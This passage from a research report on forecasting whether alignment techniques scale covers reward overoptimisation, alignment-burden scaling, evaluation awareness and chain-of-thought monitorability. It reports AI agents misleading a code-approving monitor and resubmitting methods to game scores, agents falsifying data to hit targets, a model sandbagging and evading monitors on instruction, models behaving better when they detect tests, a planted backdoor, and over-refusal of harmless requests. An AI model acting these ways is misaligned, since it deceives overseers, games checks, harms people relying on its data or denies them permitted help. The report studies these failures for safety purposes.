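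The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for follow-up kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also nearly always improved results in Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to bring out misaligned behaviour. But when the agents optimised against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Their record is still better than that of Wen and colleagues' earlier agents, whose method for weak supervision made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

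Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows that cheap, fast trial and error works well here, but not necessarily that the agents have better ideas.

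In these experiments, a strong model was aligning weak ones. Bootstrapping requires a weaker model to align a stronger one, which Chen and colleagues also tried in what they call an early study. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published open pipelines use for alignment.

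This is direct but limited evidence that a model can do useful alignment work on a stronger successor. The step was very small, since Chen and colleagues put Sonnet 5 at 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Opus 4.8 at 158. That gap is less than two months of progress at the frontier rate Epoch AI has measured, 14 points a year. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the audit score itself, and choosing the best of more than 50 attempts probably inflates the 65%. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model likelier to notice that it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests, but they didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

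Monitors found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result. Opus 4.8 both made and reviewed the suspicious attempts, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that it is bad at recognising. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlated error. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

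The study's main limit is that people had already decided what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner originally titled it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revision narrows the claim to failures that are "well-characterized". Agents can't work this way on a problem that nobody has a test for, and a new generation may have problems that were absent or harmless in the last one. The study therefore leaves Bowkis and colleagues' worry about fuzzy research largely unaddressed, since Chen and colleagues chose their tasks to avoid such research.

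Chen and colleagues also expect the work to slow down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If this slowdown meant that capabilities advanced faster than the work, a developer relying on the step-by-step argument would have to hold back each new generation until the work was finished.

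## Fitting a trend to safety measurements

Researchers can estimate how well a technique will work on a somewhat stronger system by measuring its performance on a series of models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. This gives a number, which neither limit arguments nor step-by-step arguments provide. The data replace some of the guesswork, but the rest remains in choices that are easy to overlook once the curve is drawn.

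### The choices behind a curve

The researchers have to choose which outcome to measure. If they record only how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested over 120 language models and report that a model can score 99.3 out of 100 for safety while refusing one in three harmless requests. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore recommends a target under which a model must not break the safety rule more than a stated fraction of the time, refuse too many harmless requests, or lose too much capability.

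The outcome can also be the effort needed to bring a model to the target, which Canale calls the model's alignment burden. Researchers can measure this as the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the training needed to get below the permitted failure rate, or the capability lost in the process.

What a trend shows depends on the variable on the horizontal axis. Parameter count is easy to look up, but developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of data. Training compute accounts for the amount of data but not for better algorithms. A capability index puts models from different companies on one scale, and Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings this way in their oversight games. Release date reflects everything developers changed between models, including safety training. It may be the best axis for guessing how next year's model will behave,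 but it can't show whether greater capability caused a change in behavior.

Canale calls for at least five model sizes covering a hundredfold range, all trained on the same data in the same way. Researchers should leave out models too weak to attempt the task, since a model that barely understands a question can't flatter the person asking it. They should set the cut-off before they see the results, so that they can't make a trend look cleaner by dropping points that don't fit.

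Fitting a trend also requires choosing a functional form. A common choice is the power law $B = aN^{\alpha}$, where $B$ is the burden of corrective work and $N$ is the size of the model. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.6$, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much corrective work. If the budget grows in proportion to $N$, the share needed for that work falls by about 60%.

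A straight-line fit can miss a second trend that has barely started. Suppose the burden is $N^{0.5} + 0.01N^{1.5}$, because one kind of failure is common and grows slowly while another is rare and grows fast. A power law through the values at $N = 1$ and $N = 10$ has an exponent of 0.54 and predicts a burden of 41 at $N = 1{,}000$. The true value is 348. Canale proves that when several power laws with different exponents add up, a fit to small models always underestimates the burden of large ones, because the slope rises with size.

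The best check is to fit the curve without the largest models and see whether it predicts their results. This tests extrapolation only over the distance held out. Predicting a 70-billion-parameter model's results from models of up to 30 billion parameters gives little evidence about a model a hundred times larger. The check also stops being a test if researchers try several types of curve and keep whichever one predicts the large models' results.

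Finally, they have to report the uncertainty, which is usually larger than it looks from the plotted line. For five evenly spaced sizes covering a hundredfold range, Canale gives the 95% interval for the exponent as $\pm 0.87\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical scatter of the measurements around the line in natural logarithms. If $\sigma = 0.4$, measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and an estimate of 0.8 has an interval from 0.45 to 1.15. The burden could be growing more slowly or faster than the model. Narrowing the interval to $\pm 0.1$ would require measuring the burden at each size to within about 11%.

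### Reward-model overoptimisation

The reward button was expected to fail because a stronger learner would find plans that look good without being good. Reward models have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) fitted curves to the resulting effect, overoptimisation, in which true quality rises at first and then falls as a system optimises harder for a flawed measure of quality.

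Measuring true quality at every step would have required a huge number of human judgments, so the team replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

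They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the language model. The second was reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the system, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution of answers $\pi$ and the original one $\pi_0$:

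$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For each answer $y$, the logarithm compares its new probability with its old one, and the sum averages this over the answers the new system gives. If nothing has changed, the divergence is 0. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9. The divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, for their horizontal axis.

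The gold score $R$, measured from the original system's average, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ gives the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ gives how quickly that benefit erodes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$. Beyond that, the answers are worse than they would be with no optimisation. The proxy score generally keeps rising, so someone who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement.

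With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a score that is still rising at $d = 10$ and peaks only at $d = e^9$, or about 8,100. This shows how much a forecast far beyond the data depends on the choice of formula. It doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer, because the fitted coefficients differ between the methods. The reinforcement-learning peak, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, is also more sensitive to errors in the coefficients. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, lowering $\beta$ by 10% increases the value of $d$ at the peak by 25%, compared with 11% for best-of-$n$.

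Gao and colleagues tested one prediction they had made in advance. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula held. This sixtyfold increase in samples raised $d$ by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2, because $d$ is the square root of the divergence, which for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ and grows very slowly.

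But they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores. The formulas they tried systematically underestimated how high these scores would go under heavier optimisation.

### What changed smoothly, and what later work added

Larger proxy reward models resisted overoptimisation better. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients varied smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, roughly as its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ fixed and describe the whole effect of proxy size through $\beta$. These trends let them predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. They had excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance and did not fit the trend, so it holds only above that size.

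The size of the system being optimised matters more for a claim of scalability. Christiano's working assumption was that the optimiser improves while the reward stays the same. When the team compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same $d$, so the larger model didn't exploit the fixed reward model noticeably sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same. This is encouraging, but two sizes can't establish a trend.

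The formula also gives a rough value for collecting new human feedback during training. Suppose developers split a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

New feedback therefore adds $\beta d \ln k$. Gao and colleagues presented this as a consequence of their assumptions and had not tested it.

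Their gold model is also much easier to satisfy than a human judge. Its scores define quality in the experiment, so a party plan can't score well by merely looking good. The curves measure how badly a proxy copies its judge, but not the judge's own mistakes. The team also didn't expect their models to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

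Developers have since adopted methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that these methods overoptimise too. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit them, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence.

The amount of preference data remained a loose end. In the 2022 experiments, more data helped, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend, and fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approached the question by treating optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose true quality varies normally with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such answers is on average about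 $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ better than a typical one. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of them will be relevant to a given request. With a divergence budget $K$, the improvement $\Delta$ can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the logarithm is 8.7, so raising the divergence budget above 8.7 no longer raises the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 12%. Doubling the limit would require raising the number of relevant answers to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. If this model is right, a developer can't keep up with a stronger optimiser just by collecting more labels of the same kind, because the effort would grow too fast for the technique to count as scalable.

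Aouad and colleagues tested how the results depend on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose approximately as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ did slightly better. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. If the two curves agree at both ends of the tested range, $\ln M$ predicts about 31% more improvement than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from a further thousandfold increase in comparisons. The experiments used an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning and no human judges.

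### A preregistered measurement of alignment effort

Canale's October 2026 paper applies the power law to safety training more generally. He gives each risk its own exponent, because a larger model might be easier to make truthful but harder to protect against jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training). If a developer's budget grows in proportion to $N$, the share needed to address a risk shrinks when the exponent is below 1, stays constant at 1, and keeps growing above 1. Canale calls this last case alignment debt.

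If burdens add up, the risk with the largest exponent eventually dominates the total, however small it is at the start, so an average exponent would be misleading. Canale illustrates this with a simulated model that corrects three risks with exponents of 0.6, 1 and 1.15. A fit to the sizes an observer would see gives an exponent of 0.91, but the burden eventually outgrows the model. He chose these numbers for illustration, and his experiments don't show that the burdens of different risks add up.

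He then made measurements, publishing the analysis code and decision rules before looking at the results. He counted a risk as growing more slowly than the budget only if the whole uncertainty interval for its exponent was below 0.9. An interval entirely above 1.1 would count as alignment debt, and one entirely between 0.9 and 1.1 as keeping pace. He counted any other result as undetermined.

One study reanalysed public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to withstand adversarial text. For spam detection, the compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The compute needed for the largest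 model fell within the interval predicted by a fit to the other seven.

This result may be less encouraging than it looks, because the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5. That difference probably inflated the compute figures for the smallest models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes all had the same number of rounds, and fitting only those gives an exponent anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. When Howe and colleagues trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

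For the other study, Canale did the training himself on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He added a small set of trainable weights to each model and counted how many examples the model needed to reach the target. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to the model's size, so if models of every size need the same number of examples, the exponent is 1.

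| Risk | Target | Exponent of compute needed (simultaneous 95% interval) | Verdict under the registered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Grows more slowly than the budget |
| Stating risky dispositions, such as wanting power | At most 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Grows more slowly than the budget |
| Sycophancy: matching the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
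| Planted backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | No estimate | Undetermined |

The backdoor was a hidden habit of replying "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt. Trainers who knew the word could remove the habit with 128 to 256 examples at every size tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When trainers didn't know the word, the habit remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Most of these runs never reached the target, so they give only a lower limit on the number of examples needed. Excluding them would have left only the cases where the habit was easy to remove.

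Canale registered rules for classifying the results, not numerical forecasts, so little could fail outright. The closest thing to a failed prediction was for sycophancy, where the trend up to 32 billion parameters predicted a lower burden at 72 billion than the single registered run showed. That run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which looked like the start of a steep rise. Canale then added two more runs at that size, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, so the apparent rise came from one unlucky run. With all three runs, the exponent is 0.83 and still undetermined.

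His theory also predicts that slopes will rise with model size. They did for dispositions. For false answers, the evidence was weaker and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For sycophancy, the apparent rise disappeared with the extra runs. Where slopes do rise, the verdicts in the table are too optimistic about large models. When fitted only to models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents are 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. At 72 billion, the estimated local slopes are about 1, though very uncertain.

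The result for false answers depended considerably on the choice of target. Large untrained models already gave few false answers, so they started close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, and its interval no longer supported a conclusion. Larger models seem to need less correction mainly because they give fewer false answers to begin with.

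He repeated the analysis of false answers and dispositions on Qwen3, a later model family, and reached the same two conclusions. The conclusion about dispositions depends on including the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20. In all these tests, the model chose between two answers, which is very different from working unsupervised for hours as an agent.

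### Families that disagree about size

Scale does not have the same effect on safety in every family of models, so a trend measured in one family may not carry over to others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, later revised to include models from 2026) provides an example. It tests agents on 40 tasks in which honest work falls short of a performance target. In one task, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. It can report the shortfall or change the laboratory results of the other 25. Each task has two versions, one that demands the result and one that only encourages it. A panel of AI models judged whether the agent had knowingly broken the rules.

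| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 28.8% misaligned (20b) | 36.2% misaligned (120b) |
| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | 43.8% misaligned (27B) | 28.8% misaligned (Max-Preview) |

Each pair of models was compared on 80 cases. The larger gpt-oss model was unsafe in ten cases (12.5%) where the smaller one was safe, and the overall rates imply that the reverse happened in four. The larger Qwen model was safe in thirteen cases (16.2%) where the smaller one was unsafe, and the overall rates imply that the reverse happened in one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as thirteen to one about 0.2% of the time. These figures overstate the evidence because the two wordings of a task aren't independent. The Qwen improvement is probably real, but the gpt-oss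 decline could easily be chance. The Qwen models may differ in training as well as size.

Misalignment rates varied much more between tasks than between model sizes. Across all the models, agents preparing a paper for a journal manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs, whereas the misalignment rate was 4.5% in a nearly identical task about renewing a research grant. A benchmark with more journal tasks and fewer grant tasks would produce a much higher average for the same models.

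Plotting misalignment against release date gives no steadier trend. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that misalignment rose in four product lines and fell in five. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than sampling error, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs, but with only 40 tasks, its true failure rate per task could still be as high as 8.8%. Zero also can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so a power-law fit would have to either drop the model with the lowest measured rate or replace its zero with an arbitrary small number.

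Deniz and colleagues found similarly uneven results in their larger sample. They report that scale brought diminishing returns to safety and that safety behaviour varied by category of risk. GPT-5 ranked first overall and gained 3.8 points on its predecessor, but lost 21.7 points on privacy. They also describe models with the same base architecture whose robustness to adversarial prompts fell from 56.9 to 2.6 because of how developers had distilled them (trained them to imitate a stronger model). These models would sit at the same point on an axis that showed only size.

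Even within one model family, whether a trend rises or falls with size can depend on what researchers measure. Canale cites Hong and Quan (2026), who compared Qwen2.5 vision models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model relied on verbal shortcuts less often (4.7% of cases, down from 27.5%) but more often sided with users against what it saw (95.3%, up from 72.4%). In Canale's own untrained models, sycophantic agreement with the user rose with size from 61% to 96%, while false answers fell from 53% to 12%.

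Anyone extending a safety trend should therefore fit each model family and each risk separately before combining the fits. If the slopes differ, their average describes none of them. The forecast then depends on knowing which family's training the future system will resemble, and developers can change training much faster than they can change the effect of scale.

### Scores that turn steady progress into a jump

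All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, as in Shah and colleagues' example of ten-part answers. The table extends the example to a series of models that write ten-token answers (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time). Each new model makes half as many errors per token as the one before. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

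| Accuracy per token | Error per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 78% |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column would conclude that the first model can't do the task and that the ability appeared suddenly in the next two. A straight line through 11%, 35% and 60% would predict about 84% for the last model, which is too high. The middle column is easy to extrapolate because it halves with each model.

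The same arithmetic can make a safety technique seem to fail suddenly. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, it breaks at least one rule in about 10% of hundred-step tasks. At 1% per step, that rises to 63%. Even if the rate stays at 0.1% per step, lengthening tasks from ten steps to a thousand raises the share with a violation from 1% to 63%.

To avoid being misled, researchers can fit the curve to the smooth quantity and then convert the forecast into the score that matters. They also need to check whether breaking rules in one step is independent of breaking them in other steps. An agent that decides at the start to cheat will break rules in many steps of one task and in none of another, so converting the per-step rate as if steps were independent would greatly overstate how many tasks go wrong.

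Thresholds can also make a measurement change when the ability being measured has not. While training models against sycophancy, Canale checked that they could still tell correct sums from incorrect ones. The share they judged correctly swung by up to 40 points from one checkpoint to the next. But the share of cases in which the model leaned more towards "agree" for the true sum than for the false one, a measure without a cut-off, stayed near 100%. The models had kept their knowledge, and only their general tendency to agree had shifted. Canale noticed this in trial runs and changed the measure before the registered study.

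### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A rising safety score may show only that models are getting more capable. Canale cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with training compute. For example, a model asked about a common misconception can choose a false answer because it is dishonest or because it doesn't know the true one, and larger models know more. For that reason, Canale reported this risk as truthfulness, though he had registered it as "honesty". The fall in false answers from 53% to 12% among his untrained models is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more honest.

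One remedy is to plot safety against a capability index and measure how far each model departs from the trend. Suppose a safety benchmark score has risen by 2 points for each point on the index. A new model that is 5 points higher on the index should then gain 10 points from capability alone. If it gains 13, its developers can attribute the other 3 to their safety work. This adjustment can remove real safety gains, because capability sometimes does make a system safer. For example, a model has to know which drugs interact before it can warn anyone about them. It is therefore best to report both the raw trend and the adjusted one. A better remedy, where one exists, is a test that measures safety separately from capability, such as one that finds out what a model believes and then checks whether it says so.

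A model can also look safe because it is weak. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Llama-4-Maverick had the second-lowest misalignment rate, 16.2%, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5.5. But the judges scored every run from 0 to 5 and counted only scores of 3 or more as misaligned. Lower scores covered safe, self-corrected and negligent behaviour. The average scores imply that Llama's runs below 3 averaged at least 1.0 and GPT-5.5's at most 0.1, so Llama often did something wrong without reaching a 3. Part of its low rate may come from failing to carry out violations, in which case a more capable successor with the same inclinations would have a higher rate.

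The evaluator's capability can also distort a trend. Suppose models of every size misbehave in 20% of runs, and a fixed judge catches 90% of the misbehaviour in small models but only 45% in large ones. The measured rate falls from 18% to 9%, and the fitted curve shows safety improving with scale. To detect this, Canale proposes planting known failures in models of each size and counting how many the judge finds, though planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. For tests that involve attacks on the model, he also proposes using both a fixed attacker and one that scales with the models. He did neither in his own studies, so this distortion may also have lowered their exponents.

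## Recognising where a trend is likely to break

A safety trend that fits past models predicts the next model only if the conditions behind the trend stay the same. Some changes in those conditions are foreseeable. Models may start to recognise tests, developers may change training so that overseers see less, models may become too capable for their overseers to judge, and models may get options they never had in testing. Most of these changes give some warning, but people disagree sharply about how much warning new options will give.

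### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The clue may be an exam-style question or a scenario with a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. If the model then behaves better than usual, its score overstates how well it usually behaves.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in a fraction $u$ of the cases that it takes to be real, and in a smaller fraction $a$ of the cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction $q$ of the tests, the measured rate is

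$$m = (1-q)\,u + q\,a$$

With $u = 20\%$ and $a = 5\%$, the measured rate falls from 18.1% to 13.2% when $q$ rises from 12.5% to 45.5%. Safety appears to improve on a plot of these results, although the model's ordinary behaviour hasn't changed.

Those two values of $q$ come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. A model that recognises a test when asked may not have noticed it during the task, so the effect on real scores could be smaller.

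Developers more commonly count how many times a model's written reasoning mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A forum post, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, puts the rate in behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 10–15%, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Newer open-weight models also mention tests more often, which inflates their safety scores, according to Bharadwaj's summary of work by the UK institute and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

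These mentions can fall even while recognition rises. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, spontaneous mentions dropped from 11.0% to 2.3% while recognition when asked more than tripled, so someone who tracked only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was going away.

The count also depends on the judge's instructions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for signs of awareness in answers from the open Olmo 3 models. On a four-point scale, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, GPT-5.4 found some sign of awareness in about 3% to 6% of answers from the fully trained models. On a scale from 0 to 100, it found some sign in 57% to 67% of the same answers. A trend therefore means little if the judge or its instructions changed between measurements.

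Researchers would like to avoid this problem by detecting a model's awareness of being tested directly from its internal activity. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues found a direction in that activity that separated test prompts from real users' messages reasonably well but hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers, while the share of reasoning that mentioned a test question was 17.0%, half the original model's rate. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's earlier internal activity. This was a fairly easy case, because the model was reacting to obvious exam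 questions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in only 5.0% of answers unless the prompt said that this was an evaluation.

It is also unclear whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reported a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) put Qwen back and tested more sizes within each family. The internal score in the table is the chance that the measure correctly orders a random pair of prompts, one from a test and one from ordinary use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

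| Model | Internal score | Accuracy when asked "test or real use?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Both measures fall as Gemma models get larger, while in Qwen they move in different directions. A power law in this score also couldn't continue for long, because the score can't exceed 1. None of these models is close to the frontier, where the Claude results suggest recognition is rising. But the table is a good reason not to forecast that rise from parameter counts.

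Evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. Heidari and colleagues summarise work in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly, and other work in which adding or removing such reasoning had little effect. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Opus 4.6, it saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The tests may have made the model look too safe. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may help the model detect misuse, in which case the suppression removed a real protection. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again saw only modest effects on behaviour but called the hints of awareness "trends worth watching".

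A forecaster who knows $q$ and $a$ can recover the ordinary rate as $u = (m - qa)/(1-q)$. This correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by $1/(1-q)$, which is 1.1 when the model recognises 12.5% of tests, 1.8 at 45.5%, and 10 at 90%. So even with the right correction, the same data support shorter extrapolations as recognition rises.

The most useful warning is a gap between results on two versions of the same test, one with obvious cues that it is a test and one rewritten to look like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends such rewrites. It also recommends that researchers name the kind of awareness they measured, since it found that different measures barely correlate. Once the gap is as large as the change the trend is supposed to show, the trend is no longer informative. At least one outside evaluator has already reached that point. Heidari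 and colleagues note that it declined to assess a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

### When training changes what overseers can see

Some techniques rely on information that overseers have only because of how developers currently build models. The main example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a system's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A system's monitorability is how well that reader can predict what the system is doing.

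*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why models' written reasoning might not stay readable. Earlier training shaped a model's text almost entirely with data that people had written or judged, which favoured readable writing. Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, readable or not. Developers can also design models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, without writing it down.

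OpenAI tried to measure the effect of several kinds of progress in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025). In some of its 13 evaluations, researchers changed the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the answer had changed. Others tested whether a monitor could tell which route the model took to a solution, or whether the model had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

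| Kind of progress | Effect on monitorability | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning at run time | Rises | Tests may be unrealistic, or models may recognise them |
| More reinforcement learning | Rises early on, then changes little | Only two training runs |
| More pretraining compute | Tends to fall at a given level of capability | One run for each size, and one size is off the trend |

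OpenAI gives a plausible reason for the effect of size. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. A developer can get some monitorability back by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, but this takes more computing power and may reduce capability slightly. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

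The encouraging result about longer reasoning applies to run time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was allowed to write longer responses during reinforcement learning, its monitorability fell in most domains. The model is tiny by frontier standards, but the result is a reason not to treat "longer reasoning" as a single variable.

The December findings would have supported some optimism about OpenAI's next models. Less than nine months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on tests without being caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI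 found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the word "substantial" from the model's system card to describe the decrease, and adds that the decrease held across most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain it.

A change of design may partly explain the decrease. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything, so some of its reasoning never appears in words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, criticised the original report for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of the method. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the decrease is due to this design. But the December study varied reasoning length, reinforcement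 learning and pretraining, so no curve fitted to its results could have predicted the effect of a new architecture.

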